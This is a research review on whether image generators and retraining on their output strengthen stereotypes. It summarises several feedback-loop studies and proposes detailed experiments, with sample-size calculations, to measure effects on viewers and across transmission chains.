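Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied feedback through labels, not generated pictures. They trained a model to label photographs of activities such as cooking. They then added new photographs, some labeled by people and some by the model, retrained the model on the larger collection, and repeated these two steps 16 times.

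For activities that the dataset associated with women, about 70% of the human labels were "female". The first model's labels were "female" 90% of the time, before any feedback. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 95% when half of each new batch had the model's labels, and 97% when four-fifths did. The share of "male" labels rose in the same way for activities associated with men. Feedback made the bias worse, but most of the increase came from training the first model, which left at most ten points for feedback to add.

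In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the researchers tracked how often the model answered "dog". After 90 rounds, that share had grown by only 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied four-fifths. The model's answers had been close to the proportions in its training data from the start, so there was little error to feed back.

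In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the pictures in the CC3M dataset with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions. They then trained OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, on each version and measured differences by gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone.

As the share of generated pictures rose, the age gap widened in how well the model found the right picture for a text, the gender gap narrowed on one test set, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the results showed no clear trend. In a separate test of models that write captions, one model's skin-tone bias score rose from 1.1 to 3.1, while gender bias showed no trend.

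Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original photographs were already unbalanced, with 2,231 people labelled White and 16 labelled Middle Eastern in one part of CC3M, so adding generated pictures with a similar skew changed little. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces when it drew several people, which may have prevented the new model from learning about gender or age. Newer generators draw faces better, so this protection has probably weakened.

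This experiment tested less of the feedback loop than its title suggests. The researchers replaced pictures once and did not train a new image generator, so they could not see whether later images became more stereotyped. They also took the prompts from captions of real photographs and kept every picture. People ordinarily ask for different things and discard most of the results.

Wyllie and colleagues trained generators on the output of earlier generators. In a chain that started from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0% of the output. In a chain that started from FairFace, which has a more even mix of people, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between groups held. Both chains ran for five to ten generations. Making real data half of each training set greatly slowed the decline.

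A later study, *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024), repeatedly added generated images to the training data of image classifiers. How bias changed depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator. The study used general image collections, including one of coloured digits, not images labelled by nationality.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, retrained a small language model five times on professional biographies it had written. They measured how much better the model recognised a profession when the biography was about one gender than the other. In one version, each generated biography began with the opening of a real one. In the other, they gave the model three real biographies as examples and it wrote a new one.

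| Rounds of retraining on its own text | Gender gap, real openings | Gender gap, real examples | General knowledge score, real openings | General knowledge score, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 32.1 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. The first round fits this, since the gap grew while the knowledge score barely fell. But by the fifth round, the model that learned from examples had almost returned to its original gap. Its knowledge score was by then about the same as guessing on a four-option test, so it may have become too poor a model to discriminate consistently. On another test, neither version's preference for stereotyped sentences rose steadily. The experiment suggests that bias can increase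 unnoticed, but it does not show that bias increases without limit.

### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement comes from how much real data the researchers kept. Suppose real photographs show a marker b points too often, and a generator adds e points to whatever its training set shows. If a share g of each new training set is generated, and people add u points by choosing which generated pictures to post, the excess after many rounds settles at:

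$$b + \frac{e + gu}{1-g}$$

The table shows how far the generator's excess ends up above that of real photographs if e is 5 points.

| Generated share of training set | No selection (u = 0) | People favour the marker (u = 5) | People avoid it (u = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 45 | 5 |

Without selection, this matches a limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved for their own setting. The bias levels off as long as some real data keep being added. If all the training data are generated and nobody corrects them, the bias rises until every picture shows the marker. That helps explain why some of the most dramatic changes occurred in chains without real data. Those chains may be a poor guide to what happens when a developer mixes new pictures with a large archive.

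The formula also shows why the generator's own error matters. When Taori and Hashimoto's model added 20 points in its first step, feedback took the figure close to 100%. The dog classifier added almost nothing, so many more rounds made little difference. The method used to select a model's output affects this error. In a test with text, Taori and Hashimoto compared sampling from the likely continuations with searching for the most probable text. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with searching. An image generator that produces varied pictures is more like the sampling method, unless its developers tune it to produce the most typical picture.

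The formula holds b constant, but if people who have seen many generated pictures start to take or caption their own photographs differently, b rises as well, and real data offer less protection. None of these retraining experiments included viewers, so their results leave out this part of the gain. People also did not choose which pictures to keep, although the table suggests that selection could matter as much as the amount of generated data.

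### Less variety or a stronger stereotype?

Retraining can make pictures more alike without strengthening a stereotype. For example, a new generator may give every Mexican the same face but draw sombreros no more often than the old one did.

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of variety over repeated retraining. Rare cases disappear first, and the output converges on something typical. In one of Wyllie and colleagues' retraining chains, which started from coloured handwritten digits, the pictures ended up resembling an 8, or all the digits on top of one another. Images can therefore lose variety without converging on a stereotype that people already hold.

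Chance alone can reduce variety, even if each generator perfectly copies the proportions in its training set. If 80% of a generator's pictures show a hat, a random sample of 20 might contain 75% or 85%, and a generator trained on that sample would start from the new share. Over many rounds, the share drifts until every picture has a hat or none does. Starting from 80%, it ends at all hats 80% of the time, so the more common marker usually takes over even though the copying doesn't favour it. If variety means the chance that two random pictures differ in whether they show a hat, about 40% of it is gone after ten rounds with 20 pictures per round, compared with about 0.1% with 10,000. Chance should therefore matter mainly for nationalities with very few pictures, and variety in a large dataset would collapse quickly only if there were some systematic error.

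*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes representation bias, in which some groups appear too often or too seldom, from stereotyping bias, which links a group to particular clothes, settings or roles that the prompt did not mention. The retraining experiments with people's faces mostly measured whether groups disappeared or whether models worked less well for them. To study national stereotypes, researchers would have to measure, for example, whether pictures of Mexicans include more sombreros with each round of retraining. No published retraining study seems to have measured nationality. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who noticed stereotyped pictures in response to captions with words such as "turban" and "tribal", and warned that these could increase ethnic bias.

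### Deliberate correction by developers

Developers change the data, the model and the instructions around it between versions, so newer products can become more or less biased for reasons unrelated to feedback. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Women were underrepresented relative to the US workforce by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, but the gap did not grow steadily: Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer 3 Medium. A runaway feedback loop should produce a more regular increase, although developers' deliberate changes could hide its effect.

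The effect of prompt rewriting depends heavily on the developer's instructions. The commercial rewriters that added fondue and koalas made pictures more stereotyped. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues told GPT-4o to rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes. It changed "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" into a request for a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. Across 34 prompts that named a nationality or similar group, the pictures failed 14% of stereotype checks on average, down from 36% without rewriting. GPT-4o also scored the pictures, which could favour its own rewriting, but the researchers agreed with about 87% of its judgements in a sample of these pictures.

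If people post the corrected pictures, the next training set will contain more Bangladeshis in offices and fewer in rural markets. In the formula, e becomes negative, so the feedback would weaken the stereotype instead of spreading it. Developers can also intervene during retraining. Wyllie and colleagues filled quotas for each group with extra generated samples, which preserved more of the balance between groups. This works for gender or race if a classifier can label the pictures, but for clothing a developer would first have to decide how many pictures of Mexicans should include sombreros.

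Correcting stereotypes can also remove too much. Barve and colleagues found that their less stereotyped pictures often showed generic city backgrounds and groups of people. A picture of Bangladesh like this would contain little that is specific to the country, and some users would reject it. In the comparisons, participants still preferred the original pictures 43% of the time. If such users reword their prompts until the familiar clothes return, they will post more stereotyped pictures than the corrected generator first gave them.

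## What experiment would settle the question?

Two separate studies would work better than one large one. Study A, described first, tests whether the images change what viewers believe, so it needs many people who don't influence each other. Study B tests for a feedback loop, so it needs groups in which each person's choices affect what later people see.

### Study A: which countries and features?

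Every feature in the study needs a known true frequency. National statistics offices publish the share of people who live in the countryside, work on farms or are over 65, all of which can show in a picture. For clothing, where such statistics are missing, researchers could ask a representative sample in each country what they wore yesterday. Each feature's true share should be between about 20% and 80%, because a set of twenty pictures can represent a 20% share with four examples but can't represent a 1% share.

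The study needs at least a dozen nationalities, some familiar to the participants and some not. Norwegians have generally met more Finns than Americans have, and Americans have met more Mexicans, so running the study in both countries would separate the effect of familiarity from anything peculiar to Finland or Mexico. Avoiding nationalities that are heatedly debated would also help. Müller and colleagues left Afghans, Syrians and Ukrainians out of their news experiment because they expected attitudes to these groups to be too polarised to shift measurably.

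Before the experiment, a separate group from the same population should estimate every feature. Otherwise nobody will know whether the pictures exaggerate what viewers already believe.

### Five sets of pictures

Suppose 40% of people in an invented country live in the countryside. Participants initially guess 60%, and a generator shows a rural setting in 80% of its pictures. Each participant sees 20 pictures. The table gives the estimates the counting formula predicts for a viewer whose initial guess is based on ten remembered cases.

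| Pictures | Rural pictures out of 20 | Estimate if a picture counts as much as a real person | Estimate if it counts a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped AI images | 16 | 73% | 66% |
| AI images matched to real frequencies | 8 | 47% | 54% |
| Counter-stereotypical AI images | 4 | 33% | 49% |
| Stereotyped real photographs | 16 | 73% | 66% |
| Unrelated images | None | 60% | 60% |

Comparing the stereotyped AI images with the unrelated ones shows whether they change estimates at all. Comparing the stereotyped images with the matched AI images isolates the effect of the exaggeration, because both groups see generated people of the same nationality. Comparing the AI images with real photographs shows whether it matters that AI made the pictures. Counter-stereotypical images show how far a correction can go and whether it overshoots. In the example, they could overshoot by pushing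 the estimate to 33%, which is below the truth.

The experimenters would tell half the participants in each group that the pictures are AI-generated and the other half that they are photographs. Some of these labels would be false, but only this design, which Glickman and Sharot also used, can separate the effect of a picture's actual source from the effect of what people think its source is.

The AI images and photographs must also match in everything except their origin. For each photograph, researchers could generate several versions with the same number of people, similar ages and the same setting, then keep the one that raters find closest to the photograph in attractiveness. The raters should be human, because Alvero and colleagues found that people still judged faces from three recent commercial generators more attractive than photographs, even though automated measures scored them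 no higher. Researchers should also match the pictures on how memorable they are, by testing which ones a separate group recognises later.

### Lessons from surveys that already use AI pictures

Kulic and colleagues used Midjourney to make pictures for their survey on asylum seekers in Italy. The pictures varied six features, including gender, religion and clothing, in 144 combinations. Finding a comparable photograph for each combination would have been very difficult, and real refugees have a right to privacy. The researchers set every picture in spring or summer so that nobody would look more vulnerable because of the cold. They then tested the pictures on 94 students to check that people recognised the intended features. Study A needs the same check, because a "rural" picture won't work if viewers take it for a city park.

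Each Italian respondent judged two pictures. When the researchers analysed only the first judgement, the results for women and for Black people changed slightly. They took this as a sign that some respondents had adjusted their answers to seem fair. In Study A, each participant should therefore see only one of the five sets.

The main Italian analysis also adjusted for how vulnerable respondents thought the people in the picture were. Respondents gave that rating after seeing the picture, so adjusting for it may have removed part of the picture's effect. Study A should adjust only for things measured before respondents see a picture.

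Video is probably not worth the expense, since the AI video in *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* was no more effective than a long text. The money would be better spent on more participants and more pictures.

### Hiding the purpose

Study A needs a cover story, as Sim and colleagues had. Researchers could ask people to help a picture library by rating its images for sharpness and composition. Pictures of the chosen nationality would appear among landscapes, tools and animals. A supposedly separate general-knowledge quiz would follow, with perhaps three relevant questions out of thirty.

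At the end, participants would write down what they thought the study was about. Dropping everyone who guessed correctly could undo the random assignment, because people who saw 16 villages may guess correctly more often than people who saw tools. A better check is to describe the pictures to a separate group and ask what answers they think the researchers want. If this group's predictions differ from the real results, a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain those results.

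### What to measure

Participants would estimate what percentage of the nationality has the feature. They would also guess the incomes of ten random people from the country, to measure how uniform they think the group is. A rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) would measure attitude. An Implicit Association Test would pair the nationality with rural and urban words, to test the link shown in the pictures.

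For the decision, participants could choose whom to interview from equally qualified applicants of different nationalities. The result would be more convincing if the choice had real consequences. For example, participants could each choose a guide from people with equally good reviews, and one participant would then win a city tour with the guide they chose.

The viewer's mental picture is the hardest outcome to measure. If researchers ask people to describe a typical Mexican, they learn only what people can put into words and are willing to say. With reverse correlation, researchers instead infer the mental picture from the many choices a person makes between random variations of a face. Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* to compare how people imagine immigrants and US citizens.

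They began with one grey, blurry face, the average of many White men with neutral expressions. A computer laid a random pattern of light and dark patches over it to make one picture, and the exact negative of that pattern to make another. Each of 217 students saw 400 such pairs. One group picked the face that looked more like an immigrant, and the other picked the face that looked more like a natural-born US citizen. The researchers then averaged the patterns each student had chosen and laid the result over the original face:

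$$\text{mental picture} = \text{base face} + \frac{1}{400}\sum_{t=1}^{400} \text{chosen pattern}_t$$

A shadow under the eyes remains in the average of the chosen patterns if the student tended to pick faces with it, but averages out if it made no difference to the student's choices, because the chosen patterns were then dark there about as often as light.

New participants who did not know what the faces stood for rated the immigrant faces lower than the citizen faces on scales from 1 to 7, with averages of 4.16 and 4.49 for competence and 3.52 and 3.81 for trustworthiness. They categorised the immigrant faces as White 57% of the time and the citizen faces 68% of the time, although more than three-quarters of the students who made the faces were Asian or Latino.

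Those students felt warmly towards immigrants, averaging about 79 on a scale from 0 to 99. Neither their stated warmth nor their implicit scores reliably predicted how their immigrant faces came across. A person's mental picture may therefore be less favourable than their attitude, although both measures are noisy enough to hide a weak link. Study A should treat the mental picture as a separate outcome.

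Researchers sometimes average the faces from a whole group and have raters judge only the average. Hutchings and colleagues avoided this because averaging hides how much the individual faces differ, which can make a chance difference between groups look convincing. *Immigration documentation statuses evoke racialized faceism in mental representations* describes two studies of how people picture immigrants without legal status. The researchers had the same concern, so they had raters judge the individual faces as well as the averages.

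A noisy grey face can't show a sombrero or a village. Study A could instead show people pairs of full-length generated pictures that differ at random in clothes, age and setting, and ask which looks more like a typical Mexican. If people choose the picture with a sombrero 70% of the time when only one has it, the sombrero is part of their mental picture. Seeing hundreds of these pairs could itself change what people believe, so a separate group should do this task.

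### When to measure, and after how many pictures

Participants would answer immediately, after a week and after a month. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the effect look more durable than it is. An extra group should therefore answer for the first time after a month. If only 70% of participants return for the one-month survey, researchers who need 392 people per group have to recruit 560.

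Some participants would see one, five or 20 pictures in a single session. Others would see five a week for four weeks. The weekly group and the largest single-session group would both see 20 pictures in total, so a difference between them would come from the spacing. The weekly group would also show how much of each increase in stereotyped beliefs lasts until the next session.

### How many people?

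For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

| True effect, d | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | About 1,570 |

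With 50 people per group, a study has only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The observed difference would have to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect a true effect of 0.2 only by overestimating it almost twofold.

Testing whether the label weakens the effect requires larger groups. Researchers have to measure the difference between the effects of stereotyped and unrelated pictures both with the label and without it, then compare the two results. Each difference has its own sampling error, so each group must be twice as large. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two differences takes about 784 people in each of the four groups. If the label only halves an effect of 0.2, the gap is 0.1 and each group needs more than 3,100 people.

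Five sets of pictures and two labels make ten groups, so 784 people per group comes to 7,840. Sim and colleagues paid $5 for a 15-minute session, and at that rate the first session would cost about $39,000. Measuring people's beliefs before they see the pictures could reduce the number of participants. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, researchers need only about half as many, because they can subtract much of the variation between people. They could collect the earlier answers a month ahead, in what looks like an unrelated survey.

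Researchers also need to decide in advance what would count as no effect. With 392 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.1, the smallest effect that Müller and colleagues decided would matter in their study. To rule out 0.1, each group needs about 770 people.

### Pictures and countries are samples too

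These calculations assume that only participants vary, but pictures and countries vary too. AlDahoul and colleagues showed everyone in a group the same six pictures, so one striking detail, such as a beard, could have influenced the whole group's answers. Sim and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing each person's pictures at random from a larger pool. Similarly, an experiment about Mexicans alone can't support a conclusion about nationalities in general.

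If researchers want their conclusion to cover other pictures and countries, the uncertainty in the difference between two groups is roughly:

$$SE^2 = \frac{2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

Here SE is the standard error, n is the number of people per group, k is the number of pictures per group and m is the number of nationalities. The standard deviation of the effects is σ across individual pictures and τ across nationalities. Nobody knows these two values for national stereotypes, so the ones used here, 0.3 for σ and 0.15 for τ, are illustrative.

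A study with 12 nationalities, 40 pictures of each, and 392 people per group would detect an average effect of 0.2 only about 65% of the time, instead of 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 700 people per group, or about 500 with 24 nationalities. With only three nationalities, no number of participants would be enough, because the differences between countries would still cause too much uncertainty.

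### Study B: closing the loop

Study B would use transmission chains, in which each group works with what the previous group passed on. Each round would have four steps.

1. Twenty new participants each view 20 pictures of a nationality from the chain's image generator, mixed with other pictures.
2. After a break, each participant chooses ten pictures for a school textbook page about the country and writes a caption for each.
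3. The researchers retrain the generator on the 200 chosen pictures and their captions.
4. The retrained generator uses those captions as prompts and makes the pictures for the next 20 participants.

Low-rank adaptation can keep retraining inexpensive because it trains only a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. AlDahoul and colleagues used it to make 12 variants of Stable Diffusion XL. Each round of Study B should start from the same original model, so that bias can pass from one round to the next only through the new pictures and captions.

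If participants choose from the generator's own output, pictures of villages may persist simply because the generator offers little else. If they choose from the same library of photographs in every round, the generator can influence the next training set only by changing what people choose or write. The study should include both versions, along with four comparisons.

| Chain | Participants choose from | Generator | What could carry a bias forward |
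|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The generator's pictures | Retrained every round | Supply, people and retraining |
| Fixed library | The same photographs every round | Retrained every round | Changed people, then retraining |
| Frozen model | The generator's pictures | Never retrained | Only the captions used as prompts |
| Humans only | The fixed library, after viewing the previous group's choices | None | Only changed people |
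| Real photographs kept | The generator's pictures | Retrained on half chosen pictures, half real photographs | As in the full loop, with outside correction |
| No people | A random draw, captioned by software | Retrained every round | Only the models |

The frozen model shows how much bias can grow without retraining. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used similar logic for text. The same AI model rewrote texts in 100 successive rounds with the same instructions, so any systematic change had to come from the repetition. People then read either the original or the final version.

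The experiment needs a humans-only chain for comparison because people can create stereotypes without AI. In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, participants memorised the traits of eight women and eight men and passed on what they remembered. The women and men had exactly the same traits at the start of each chain, but gender stereotypes re-emerged as people passed the traits on.

Models' outputs can also drift without people involved. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports that pictures end up looking generic when one model draws a picture, another describes it, and the description becomes the next prompt. In a small test of five rounds per emotion, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that such a loop drew mostly young, light-skinned women. Some pictures for "sadness" showed only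 silhouettes, so nobody could reliably judge who was in them. Raters in Study B should therefore be able to answer "can't tell".

Before paying any participants, researchers could run a cheap pilot using the method from *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which used image editors to change a picture five times in a row to represent a given country. The pilot would show which nationalities' images drift most.

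### Measuring the gain

The aim is to estimate the gain, but a bias can rise even when the gain is below 1 if the generator pushes every chain towards the same stereotype. Chains of people can have a similar push. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reviews experiments in which people passed on mathematical patterns and ended up with the ones they found most natural, whatever the first person had seen.

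Researchers can separate the two by starting some chains with 30% rural pictures and others with 60%. A constant push raises both groups equally, so it cancels out of the gap between them. The average gain over T rounds is then:

$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{\text{gap after } T \text{ rounds}}{\text{gap at the start}}\right)^{1/T}$$

If the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10 over six rounds, the gain is 0.83, and the chains are converging. If it grows to 40 points, the gain is 1.05. Both groups should stay well away from 0% and 100%, where the gap would shrink simply because the share can't go further.

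Six rounds seem a reasonable minimum. The review *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a chain experiment in which people retold a story that partly contradicted gender stereotypes. People in the first two rounds still passed on the contradictory details, so a shorter study could miss a later change.

### Why the chain counts as one observation

A striking picture in the first round can affect everyone who comes later in that chain, so the 120 people in a six-round chain are not independent observations. Researchers should calculate one result per chain and compare the chains.

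Chance makes the results vary considerably. With 200 chosen pictures per round and a share of 50%, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points per round, which adds up to nearly 9 points over six rounds. If the final shares vary between chains with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a gain of 1.05 with 80% power takes about 16 chains from each starting point. With 20 people per round, each version of the loop needs 3,840 people.

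Existing studies are smaller. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports an experiment in which people revised stories in a network of 25 positions over 25 rounds. Its humans-only condition had 625 participants, only enough for one network. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had 333 people and AI agents write stories in chains, with 21 to 24 complete chains in each condition. They coordinated the participants with PsyNet, software for experiments that combine people and AI, which would also suit Study B.

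Li and colleagues completed all 24 of their AI-only chains but only 21 of their 29 humans-only chains. Study B should replace people who drop out within a round, because otherwise the humans-only chains will most often be left incomplete.

People's role in the chain also matters. In the study by Li and colleagues, one person in an otherwise AI-run chain made the stories considerably more diverse when planning them or doing the final revision, but had much less effect when writing or reviewing them. People who write prompts for an image generator might therefore correct a stereotype more than people who only choose from finished pictures. A follow-up to Study B could test this by assigning the two tasks to different groups.

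### Field and panel studies

Participants in both studies are paid to look at pictures that people may scroll past in ordinary life. A company that runs a design tool could test the effect on real work by giving half its users a generator tuned to match real frequencies when a prompt names a nationality, leaving the other half with the current one, and comparing the pictures each group publishes. This would show whether a different generator changes the pictures that reach the public, but the company would have to survey users to learn whether their beliefs had changed.

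A travel company could try stereotyped and realistic adverts for the same country and compare bookings. It should randomise by town rather than leave the choice to an advertising platform, which might show the two adverts to different kinds of people.

A panel study would question the same people every month for a year, while a browser extension recorded which pictures they saw. Recording the pictures is better than asking people how often they use AI, because most people see generated pictures that someone else made. But exposure would still not be random. Someone planning a holiday in Mexico will see more pictures of Mexico and also learn more about it from other sources.

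Correlations with AI use are even harder to interpret. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often tended to hold more sexist views, with a correlation of 0.21 for hostile sexism in their second study. Either could lead to the other, or a third factor could explain the link. Men scored higher than women on hostile sexism in the first study, so if men also use image generators more often, use and hostile sexism would correlate even if the images had no effect. Researchers can adjust for gender, but not for differences they didn't measure.

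A sudden change in a popular generator would be more informative. If one company changed how its generator depicts nationalities and a competitor did not, researchers could compare the beliefs of the two companies' users before and after the change. The competitor's users would show what would probably have happened without the change, as long as beliefs in the two groups had been following similar trends until then.

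### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Estimates rise at once but return to normal within a week | The pictures bring a stereotype to mind briefly, and only frequent exposure could matter |
| Estimates are still higher after a month, but attitudes are unchanged | People learn what a nationality supposedly looks like without liking it less |
| Stereotyped pictures change nothing, but matched ones lower the estimates | Stereotyped pictures maintain existing beliefs rather than strengthen them |
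| AI images and matched photographs have the same effect | The content matters, and AI matters mainly because it makes such pictures cheap |
| The "AI-generated" label clearly weakens the effect | People discount generated pictures when they know about them, so labels are worth using |
| All effects are smaller than 0.1 at every dose | Pictures like these have little influence on viewers, at least over a month |
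| The gain is above 1 in the full loop but below 1 with the fixed library | Stereotypes grow through the supply of pictures, without much help from changed minds |
| The gain is above 1 with the fixed library and higher than in the humans-only chains | The feedback-loop hypothesis holds in the laboratory, including the step through viewers |
| The humans-only chains have an equally high gain | People strengthen the stereotype by themselves, and AI adds little |
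| The gain is below 1 in every chain | The bias levels off or fades, though it may level off far from the truth |

After the last measurement, the researchers should tell participants which pictures AI made, which labels were false and what the true frequencies are. Statistics alone may not undo the effect of vivid examples, so participants should also see the set of pictures that matches reality. People who dropped out need the same information. The researchers should also keep the pictures from Study B off the public web, where developers could collect them as training data.
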